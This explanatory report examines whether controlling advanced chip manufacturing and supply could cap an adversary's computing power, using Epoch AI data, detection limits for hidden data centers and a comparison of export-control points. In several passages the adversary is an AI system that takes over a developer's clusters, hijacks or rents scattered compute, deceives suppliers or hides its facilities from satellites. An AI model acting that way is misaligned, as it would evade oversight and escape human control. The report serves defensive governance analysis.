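# Control of advanced chip manufacturing as a limit on an adversary's computing power

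## How advanced AI chips are made and why control of them might limit an adversary

Controlling chip manufacturing is one proposed way to limit how much computing power a dangerous actor can gather for artificial intelligence. Modern AI systems run on specialized chips. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles data on AI, these chips are made "almost entirely" by one company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Anyone who can stop TSMC's deliveries, or withhold the machines and materials it depends on, can in principle keep an actor from adding to the chips it already has.

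The adversary could be an AI system that works against human interests, a developer that takes reckless risks, or a hostile state. A cutoff denies the adversary new chips or the means of making them. A selective cutoff stops only the adversary's supply, while a general halt stops production of advanced AI chips for everyone, including defenders. Both limit only new supply and do not disable chips already in data centers.

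### Compute and how to count it

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. The size of a training run is measured in the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, and a chip's speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). With more chips, a developer can finish the same training run sooner or a larger one in the same time.

Developers use compute for research, training, and inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and the rest to research and training. According to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026), a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip) to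 train, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. Cutting off an adversary's chip supply could therefore limit the next model it trains and how many copies of a model it runs at once. It could not stop the adversary from running a few copies of a model it already has.

Chips differ in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI converts chip counts into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second (a low-precision arithmetic now common in AI work) by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

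The ratio comes from specification sheets, but real performance also depends on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, where a model works through long tasks in many steps, grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while 8-bit compute grew by a factor of 2.6. An adversary stuck with old chips would therefore probably fall behind faster on that kind of work than its count of H100-equivalents suggests.

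An actor's installed compute is all the chips it can use at a given moment, and its yearly supply is the chips it receives in a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative global stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that chip companies sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023.

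At that pace, recent purchases make up most of the stock. If sales grow steadily by a factor of 2.5 a year, the cumulative total grows by the same factor, so a year ago it was 1/2.5, or 40%, of today's level, and the past year's sales make up the other 60%. Two years ago it was 1/2.5², or 16%, so chips less than two years old make up 84%. Growth has not been perfectly steady, but an actor that wants to keep its relative position has to keep buying, which is why controlling new supply can matter even when many chips are already in use.

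### One chip from design to data center

Nvidia's Blackwell GPU, one of its recent AI chips, starts as a design. Nvidia's engineers lay out the circuits, but the company owns no fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of total AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. Older sources put Nvidia's share above 90%, but that figure counts only data-center GPUs and leaves out custom chips like Google's. Google develops its TPU with Broadcom, and Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs develops the Trainium chip with help from outside firms such as Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI's account of its methods. A design is only information, so an adversary that stole one or produced its own would still need to have the chip manufactured.

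The design goes to TSMC, which turns it into patterns on a wafer. Blackwell uses TSMC's 4NP process, part of the 5 nm generation. These generations are called nodes. Smaller numbers mean newer and denser chips, though the lengths no longer match the size of any feature on the chip.

Lithography puts the pattern on the wafer. A machine projects light from a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and the exposed areas change chemically. Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths, so the newest nodes use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of EUV machines. The technology took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography can reach about 7 nm if the fab exposes a layer several times.

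Etching tools then cut the pattern into the material beneath by removing the uncovered parts, usually with a reactive plasma. Other tools deposit new material, and the fab repeats the coating, exposure and etching until it has built the transistors and the wiring above them. Lam Research and Applied Materials in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan all sell etching equipment, so no single company controls its supply the way ASML controls the supply of EUV machines.

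TSMC's share of the chip fabrication business depends on how the industry is defined. Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share* puts it at 75% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6% for Samsung and 5% for SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports a similar estimate for the previous quarter from another research firm, TrendForce. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market research firm IDC, expects only 44% for the year because his definition also includes companies that manufacture their own designs. All of these figures include processors for cars and phones as well as AI chips. For the 3 nm and 5 nm nodes that matter here, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* reports that TSMC has the vast majority of world capacity.

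TSMC has competitors at the newest node. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) reports that Intel and Samsung both brought 2 nm products to market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC. These were a laptop processor and a phone processor, and Counterpoint's analysts still name Samsung's yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) as the obstacle to winning more advanced orders. But a defender who wanted to cut off every source of advanced chips would need Intel's and Samsung's cooperation as well as TSMC's.

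A GPU's processor performs arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can deliver the numbers, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% in the second quarter of 2026 (the figures add to 101 because of rounding). The Chinese manufacturer CXMT had reached 10% of the market for DRAM, the broader class of memory that includes HBM, but it does not appear in the HBM table.

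Advanced packaging joins the processor to the memory stacks. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, they sit side by side on a thin silicon layer full of short, dense connections. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections for a modern AI chip. TSMC also essentially controls the world's CoWoS capacity, and Zeng puts its target at 125,000 wafers a month.

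Packaging and memory may limit AI chip production more than processor fabrication does. Epoch AI calculates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply in 2025, by value, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. Most advanced processor wafers went into other products. An adversary that obtained some of those wafers would still need memory and packaging, which had almost no spare capacity.

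Finally, the finished GPU goes into a server, and the server into a data center with power, cooling and fast networks. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling or storage. Ownership at this stage is also fairly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. These owners are not the only users, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they run on. Epoch AI also estimates from customs records that about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

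### The argument for a cutoff

The case for using this chain against an adversary has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI at large scale needs many advanced chips.
2. Those chips come from a few plants.
3. Governments or companies can deny the output of those plants to a chosen actor.
4. Therefore a defender can hold down the growth of that actor's compute, and need not be cleverer than the actor to do so.

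Chip control interests people who worry about AI systems more capable than their makers largely because an adversary can't compute with a chip that TSMC never shipped to it, however well it can program. Many other defenses depend on the defender's skill relative to the adversary's. Software security, for example, stops working as a barrier if an AI system finds flaws faster than people can repair them.

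A capable adversary might still get around these controls by finding algorithms that need fewer chips, deceiving a supplier, or breaking into someone else's data center. Sastry and colleagues argue that a data center's owner can easily expel intruders once it detects them. That is true of an ordinary thief, but an adversary that hides well could use the chips for a long time before being detected.

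Past growth in AI gives the first premise some support. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to using more chips, 27% to better chips and 33% to longer training runs. A complete cutoff would block the first two sources, which account for about two thirds of that growth. The adversary could still train for longer on the chips it has.

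Judging a real case means testing the three premises separately. The first, that large-scale AI needs many advanced chips, depends partly on how far better algorithms reduce that need. The second, that the chips come from a few plants, would fail if older equipment could make adequate substitutes, or if the adversary could seize or rebuild part of the supply chain. The third, that the adversary can be denied the chips, depends on who has the authority to order it and on how many chips still reach the adversary through stockpiles, smuggling and rental. The export controls on China offer a partial test of all three, since they are the closest anyone has come to trying a cutoff. If all the premises hold, the adversary's loss can be calculated, and it depends on how much compute the adversary starts with.

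A cutoff could limit the growth of an adversary's compute, but it would leave the adversary with the chips it already has. An adversary that held 5% of the world's installed AI compute on the day of a cutoff could keep training models and running copies of them on those chips, which generally last for several years. It might also keep receiving new chips for some time, depending on which stage of the supply chain was cut off. If the chips it already had were enough to do the harm, the cutoff would come too late. A cutoff is more useful against a danger that grows with the adversary's compute over months and years.

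### From *Slowing Moore's Law* to compute governance

Gwern Branwen's essay *Slowing Moore's Law* gives an early version of the argument, using figures that mostly date from 2004 to 2017. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Branwen was concerned about whole brain emulation, the simulation of a particular human brain on a computer, which some writers regard as an existential risk. The essay argues that emulation would need enormous computing power, which would require further decades of Moore's law, and that global regulation of fabs could delay emulation because Moore's law relied on a small number of very expensive fabs.

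Much of the essay documents how concentrated the world's chip manufacturing was. Fewer than 14 companies did most of it. Twenty companies could produce chips at the old 130 nm node, but only five could at 22 or 20 nm, the newest at the time. A new fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and one that TSMC planned to start in 2015 was projected to cost $26 billion. Branwen compares that with the Manhattan Project, which cost $25–30 billion in 2012 dollars.

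Branwen also argues that economies of scale are too strong for pressure on large fabs to simply push the industry toward many small ones, as it might if large plants were only slightly cheaper. A plant's output gets cheaper and better the more it has produced, so a scattered industry would make more expensive chips and improve them more slowly, which is what the regulator wanted.

The reply works well for Branwen's purpose of slowing the whole field, but less well for a selective cutoff, because a hostile state that badly wants chips may accept prices that would ruin a commercial firm.

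Branwen does not claim that slowing Moore's law would be a good idea, and acknowledges that more expensive processors would hurt poorer countries and economic growth. He also argues that the law's run of more than 60 years shows little about how it would fare against determined opposition, because nobody had seriously tried to slow it and governments had heavily subsidized it.

A 2024 paper by Sastry and 18 other researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and other institutions moved the discussion from one feared technology to the governance of AI in general. It gives four reasons why policymakers can govern AI more effectively through compute than through data, algorithms or skilled people.

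Compute is detectable because large AI data centers fill buildings the size of several football fields and use roughly as much power as a town. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same operations at the same time. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and the paper cites the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method. Compute is also quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications. Its supply chain is concentrated, and high barriers to entry make it hard for new suppliers to appear quickly.

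Excludability and concentration matter most for limiting an adversary's compute. Excludability makes it possible to deny access, and concentration reduces the number of companies that have to take part. Detectability and quantifiability matter for counting what the adversary already holds. Sastry and colleagues caution that an owner could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and that training spread over many small sites would be harder to spot. They also warn that specialized systems can be dangerous with little compute, which no limit on large-scale supply would prevent.

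By 2026 some writers saw the concentration of chipmaking in a few plants as an advantage that could be lost. Barnett calls it "a governance asset that should be actively preserved" and recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep fabrication from spreading. At a minimum, he argues, governments should let such equipment go only to places likely to accept future inspection. He reasons that new chips are easy to track from the start when few plants make them, while chips already sold and scattered are much harder to find. He thinks the ability to track new production would be difficult to regain once lost. A technique for making chips without giant fabs would also remove the advantage, but Barnett thinks this unlikely in the near term because new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature.

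Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, writes that the period of concentrated manufacturing is already shrinking. That would be a problem for the controls he studies, which governments would build into the chips, because the more ambitious ones could take years to put in place. One estimate he cites is that they need 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

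Market figures do not show the narrowing yet. TSMC's share of contract chipmaking rose from 65% in the second quarter of 2024 to 75% in the third quarter of 2026, by Counterpoint's count, though price increases account for part of the recent revenue growth. SMIC's share has stayed at about 5% since mid-2025. SK Hynix's share of HBM fell from 64% to 50% in a year, but the share it lost went to Samsung, another of the same three producers. Revenue is a slow indicator, however, because a state that made a modest number of expensive chips for its own use would barely change these percentages. Barnett's export controls are meant to prevent that kind of producer.

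## Measuring the computing power the adversary already holds

A cutoff stops only new chips, so a defender first has to estimate the adversary's existing stock. The method depends on who the adversary is. A developer works in large data centers owned by companies that publish accounts. A state can commandeer the chips of companies on its territory and can hide some of them. An AI system spread over small clusters that it has rented or broken into owns none of its chips, so any record of them is under someone else's name.

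### What developers and states hold

The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, which counts owners and users separately. It finds that the five largest American cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

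Owners rent out much of this capacity or use it for other business, so a developer's usable compute has to be estimated separately. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for five leading developers. They show roughly how much compute a reckless developer, or an AI that had taken over a developer's clusters, might hold.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of the 20.2 million sold worldwide |
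|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 8.6% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 7.8% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.9% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 4.9% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 3.0% |

The OpenAI figure is based on the company's disclosure that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. To convert that power into a number of chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new capacity each year contained the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, then divides the power by what each type of chip draws once installed in a server (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives a similar result, 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The Anthropic figure is weaker because it rests mainly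 on a competitor's estimate, the 1.4 gigawatts that OpenAI attributed to Anthropic in a memo to investors.

How much computing power an adversary holds depends on how far its control reaches. An AI that controlled only DeepMind's clusters would have about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, but one that controlled all of Google's would have 5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, rent their chips, so a handful of cloud companies could end their access without any action at a chip factory.

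Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, but only 12 to 16 million were running, because installation takes three to six months. An adversary with 5% of these would have owned about 1 million, with perhaps 600,000 to 800,000 running. The rest would start running after the cutoff, so a defender who counted only running chips would underestimate the adversary's stock.

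China is the obvious example of a state adversary. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies owned. The estimate covers officially purchased chips and Huawei's chips. These belong to companies, not the government, though the government could presumably requisition them. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, includes smuggled and rented chips and puts the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

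ChinaTalk reached that number by two methods. One author added up the chips from every source, while another worked backwards from the compute that China's models would need for training and use, and they compared results only at the end. The agreement is encouraging, but with ranges this wide it could be luck, and ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude. On these figures, China could have from about 5% to more than 20% of the world's compute, depending on what counts as holding a chip.

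### Chips without a known owner

A defender also has to worry about unrecorded chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's ownership data to put a rough limit on their number. Of 20.2 million "frontier AI chips", Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to an owning company and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

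Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents. The total of 20.2 million can't settle the question alone, because a table that Epoch AI compiled in January 2026 adds up to about 20.7 million physical chips, even with the last quarter of 2025 incomplete. The components are more informative. The five big cloud companies' 71% share of the total is 14.3 million. Epoch AI credits xAI with another 0.55 million H100-equivalents and CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud company, with 0.85 million. These add up to 15.7 million, exactly the traced figure.

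The Chinese number, 1.12 million, supports the same conclusion. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, chips that Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules. The H20s alone would therefore push a count of physical chips above 1.12 million, but they amount to only 0.22 million H100-equivalents.

A total in H100-equivalents leaves out the number of physical chips, which matters to anyone searching for hidden hardware. One million H100-equivalents could be about 400,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 6.7 million H20s, and the H20s would need far more space and many more servers.

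Most of the 3.36 million are probably not hidden. Epoch AI lists the likely owners as dozens of small cloud companies, projects backed by non-US governments, businesses that buy their own hardware, and scientific laboratories. Tesla, for example, told investors that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That figure is a judgment rather than a count, but it gives a rough ceiling on the size of the largest secret cluster. An adversary that had secretly bought all of those chips would hold about 5% of the world's compute.

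Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced only 15% of the 20.2 million to specific facilities. Epoch AI was looking only for very large sites, so a determined government could surely find more.

### Why small facilities are hard to find

Satellites can pick out a large data center by its cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and sheds the heat through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building needs only about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual.

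A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only air-cooled chillers, which hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have. A facility with 100 fits into a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

The evidence for the boundary at 10,000 H100-equivalents is weak. It comes from a program that Joshua Clymer built to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no facilities between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the method's true limit could be well under 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten also acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better than open research.

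Electricity records are of limited use for finding AI data centers. AI chips draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, a manageable number to check. Above 0.1 megawatts the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000, and those sit among millions of other businesses with similar demand. Investigators would also need the utility's cooperation, which a hostile state would refuse, whereas they could use satellites without permission.

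All of this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide. If it is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although they consider the upper end difficult to conceal and say the subject needs more research. A disguised building may go unrecognized in satellite images, but its operator still has to buy chips, hire staff and arrange a power supply, so defenders would depend more on sales records, informants and whistleblowers.

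Hiding a million H100-equivalents would be much harder than hiding 10,000. They would need about a gigawatt of power, spread over ten secret sites of 100,000 each or a hundred of 10,000 each. Every additional site brings more employees and suppliers who might reveal the secret. A state could perhaps manage it, but a private company probably couldn't.

Searching for buildings does little against an AI spread over rented or hijacked clusters, because the data centers may be well known and their owners honest. The defender needs to know who is using the chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were available for commercial rental. An AI that obtained 1% of that pool would have 90,000 H100-equivalents, less than half a percent of the world's compute. The 1% is an illustration, and the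 ownership data can't show whether the real share would be a hundredth of that or ten times as much. Only audits by the cloud companies could narrow the range.

### What a fixed stock can train

Suppose the adversary has 1 million H100-equivalents, about 5% of the 2025 total, and never receives another chip. Assume each performs 10^15 operations per second at its peak and that a training run achieves 40% of that speed. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the stock can perform:

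10^6 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^27 FLOP

The assumed speed is cautious, at about half the H100's official rating of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI. It fits the 16-bit arithmetic that developers have commonly used for training. A run done entirely in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization could reach about 6 × 10^27 FLOP.

The largest published estimate of training compute for any model is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. The adversary could therefore perform six times that much computation in 90 days, or the same amount in about 15 days. No estimate exists for the closed models of 2026, so people outside the companies can't compare the adversary's total with the compute used to train the newest systems.

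A real developer would do less, because it needs chips for other work. About half of OpenAI's compute served users in 2025, and Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If the adversary gave half its chips to research and a third of those to one large training run, it could still produce a model on the scale of Grok 4 every 90 days.

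An AI with scattered clusters has a bigger problem, because ordinary training needs fast connections between chips. A thousand clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents have the same total capacity as one cluster of a million, but each small cluster working alone could perform only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. Methods for training one model across distant sites would reduce this handicap, and Barnett lists progress in such methods as one way governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

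Even a small cluster could exceed some of the training limits proposed for international agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals, which would ban training runs above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, could perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. That would exceed the limits in two of the four proposals, and a cluster of 1,000 could exceed the strictest.

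### How many copies it can run

The group of chips running a model has to hold its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at about 1 terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 could hold the weights, and 16 (two standard servers) would leave room for the text the model is working on. A million H100s would make 62,500 groups of 16.

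Each group can handle many tasks at once, so the number of working copies is larger. To estimate it, assume that:

- the model uses 50 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), since many large models activate only a fraction of their weights at a time;
- each of those parameters requires two operations, so one token takes 10^11 FLOP;
- on long tasks the chips achieve only 1% of 10^15 operations per second, because they spend most of their time waiting for data from memory;
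- each copy produces 50 tokens per second.

At 1% of its peak, a chip produces 100 tokens per second, enough for two copies, so one million chips could run about 2 million copies.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. If short tasks and careful scheduling raised utilization to 10%, the same chips could run 20 million copies. A model that used ten times as many parameters per token would cut the original estimate to 200,000. Developers of closed models don't publish the numbers needed to choose between these cases. Two million copies working around the clock would work about as many hours as 8 million people with 40-hour weeks, though hours don't measure the quality of the work.

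H100-equivalents are also a poor measure of capacity for running models. An H20 counts as only about 15% of an H100, but ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running models because of its fast memory. If so, China's H20s, which count as 0.22 million H100-equivalents in its total, could run models as well as 1.5 million H100s. A defender worried about how many copies of a model an adversary can run should count memory as well as arithmetic.

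The table applies the same training and copy assumptions to smaller stocks, together with Koopmanschap and Barten's account of how visible they would be.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Training in 90 days | Copies on long tasks | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 200 | Fits in a container, with no distinctive cooling |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2,000 | Resembles many ordinary commercial buildings |
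| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 20,000 | Mostly detectable unless concealed |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 200,000 | Difficult to conceal, but not impossible |

### Whether the existing stock is already enough

These numbers support a serious objection to chip cutoffs. If an adversary can already train large models and run millions of copies, limiting the growth of its computing power may come too late. Barnett argues that restraining the use of a dangerous model is much harder than preventing its training, because the weights are easy to copy and only a few chips are needed to run them. He is especially concerned about models that can do AI research, since they might improve algorithms quickly without further large training runs.

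For some kinds of harm, the objection seems right. If a model could help design a biological weapon or carry out one devastating cyberattack, the adversary might need only a few dozen copies, which a hundred H100-equivalents in a container could run. Stopping deliveries from TSMC would make no difference, and neither would reducing the adversary's share of world compute from 5% to 1%.

A large stock of chips does not by itself cause a catastrophe. Five developers each had between about 0.6 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and no catastrophe followed. This is weak evidence about a hostile actor, because those companies weren't trying to cause a catastrophe and their models were less capable than today's. But it suggests that the danger depends on the model and its operator's aims as much as on the number of chips. A stock too small to be dangerous with one model could be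 large enough with a more capable one.

The main reply to the objection is that many routes to catastrophe involve a long contest against opponents who adapt. The adversary might need to find software flaws before defenders repair them, or build weapons faster than others build countermeasures. In such a contest, the adversary's compute has to be compared with everyone else's. With 1 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents, it is outnumbered about 19 to 1. If it receives no more chips while the others double their stock, the ratio becomes about 38 to 1.

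Suppose two sides race to find 1,000 flaws in widely used software, and each side's chance of finding a flaw first is proportional to its compute. An adversary outcomputed 19 to 1 finds about 50 of the flaws first, and one outcomputed 38 to 1 finds about 26. A cutoff that moves the ratio from 19 to 1 to 38 to 1 therefore prevents nearly half the damage if damage grows with each flaw the adversary exploits, but it achieves very little if one flaw is enough to cause the catastrophe.

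The 19 to 1 ratio also overstates the defenders' advantage, because most of their chips are used for other things. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers in the first table together used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to cloud customers, smaller developers, and systems that recommend posts and advertisements. If defenders devoted a tenth of their compute to the contest, their advantage would be 1.9 to 1. Moving another tenth of their existing chips to defense would help as much as doubling their entire stock, and would probably be faster.

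Relative size also changes slowly. During the first 90 days, the adversary could complete a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP while the balance of compute shifted only slightly. The reply therefore works best for contests that last for years. It also requires a selective cutoff, because a general halt would leave the ratio near 19 to 1 for as long as both sides' chips kept working.

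## Choosing which supplies to cut and who can order it

A defender could interrupt the supply of AI chips at any stage, from the repair of the machines that print their circuits to the sale of finished GPUs. The right stage depends on how the adversary gets its chips. Refusing to sell lithography machines to a developer that buys Nvidia's GPUs would achieve nothing. But China has its own fabs. SMIC uses foreign DUV machines to make AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. A defender could slow that production by withholding machines, spare parts or memory.

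Suppliers at the early stages of chip production can't easily cut off a single buyer of finished chips. SK Hynix, for example, sells HBM for Nvidia's GPUs but has no say over which data centers receive them. Withholding the memory would hurt all of Nvidia's customers, including the defenders. If an adversary buys or rents finished chips, a selective cutoff therefore has to block the sale or rental. A cutoff aimed at a state with its own fabs can also block supplies at earlier stages.

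### Six points of control

The delays in the table run from the day of the cut to the day the adversary starts receiving fewer finished chips. They are rough estimates that assume ordinary production times and no stockpiles.

| What the defender cuts | Who controls it | Delay | What could replace it | Cost to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | Nvidia, Google, AMD and other designers, under US law | Weeks | Smuggled, rented or domestic chips | Lost sales for the designers, which other buyers partly make up |
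| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC | 1–2 months | Packaging firms in the adversary's country | Small if selective |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | 2–4 months | CXMT's memory, or slower types | Small if selective |
| Wafer production | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel at the newest nodes | 4–6 months for new orders | SMIC, at about 7 nm | Small if selective, very large in a general halt |
| Lithography machines | ASML, with Nikon for DUV | Years | Machines already installed, later Chinese ones | Lost sales for toolmakers, fewer older chips for cars and electronics |
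| Servicing and spare parts | ASML and other toolmakers | Unknown, perhaps one year to several | Local engineers, parts from other machines | Lost service income, fewer older chips |

A selective cut in packaging or HBM costs suppliers little because both were almost fully booked in 2025. TSMC could give the adversary's packaging slots to customers who were already waiting. ASML could not replace its Chinese customers so easily. Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* that ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025.

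Bans on chipmaking machines also affect products unrelated to AI. Hindustan Times reports that China makes about two thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics. Without new DUV machines, China could not expand that production, and buyers elsewhere would face a tighter supply.

Replacing the machines would be harder than replacing the chips. *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* (Tom's Hardware) reports that China has no domestic equivalent of ASML's and Nikon's immersion DUV machines for volume production. The Chinese toolmaker SMEE has built an immersion DUV machine, but nobody has confirmed that any fab uses it in production. A lithography machine is also much harder to smuggle than a GPU, since it weighs many tonnes and needs specialists to install it.

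### Why a ban on machines takes years to work

If the US government bans the sale of finished chips to an adversary, the adversary receives only the chips already in transit. Its computing power in use keeps growing for a while as it installs the chips that have arrived.

Cutting off supply at the fab takes longer to affect the adversary. An advanced wafer spends roughly three to four months in the fab, and packaging and testing take another month or two. If TSMC refused new orders from the adversary but completed existing ones, chips would keep arriving for four to six months. TSMC could shorten this to weeks by also holding back the wafers in progress.

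Those months matter when the world's stock of compute is growing 2.5-fold a year. Suppose an adversary holds 1 million H100-equivalents, about 5% of the world total, and has been receiving 5% of new supply. It would end up with about 1.08 million (1 million × 2.5^(1/12)) if deliveries stopped after one month, and about 1.47 million if they stopped after five. Choosing the slower control point would therefore give it nearly 400,000 more.

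Lithography machines are different because a fab doesn't use them up. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese fabs have more than doubled their stock of DUV machines since the end of 2023 and now own at least 340. A sales ban would only stop the fabs from adding more, and all the machines they already own would still be printing chips the day after.

Suppose those fabs would have expanded by 20% a year without the ban (an invented rate). After one year of the ban, they would produce 17% less than they would have without it, and after three years 42% less, though their actual output would not have fallen. Stockpiled machines would delay this effect. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), the memory makers CXMT and YMTC already have enough DUV machines in store for three years of expansion.

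A ban on machines is therefore almost useless in an emergency, but it can work well against a state over a decade. A ban on finished chips acts quickly but gives the state a strong reason to expand its own production, which a machine ban would then hold back. By late 2026 the US Congress was considering both. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would restrict the machines.

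### Whether cutting off servicing would work sooner

Restricting servicing looks like a way to avoid the delay, because it affects machines that fabs already own. TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026) describes American restrictions spreading from chips and new equipment to maintenance and components. IO+ calls servicing "the critical lever" and says that without ASML's maintenance, yields in Chinese fabs would start to fall within 12 to 18 months.

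IO+ gives no source for that figure, and no public engineering study appears to support it. Zhang reports only that chipmakers rely on ASML's support to limit interruptions and improve their machines' performance. That reliance makes some loss very likely, but it doesn't show how much or how soon.

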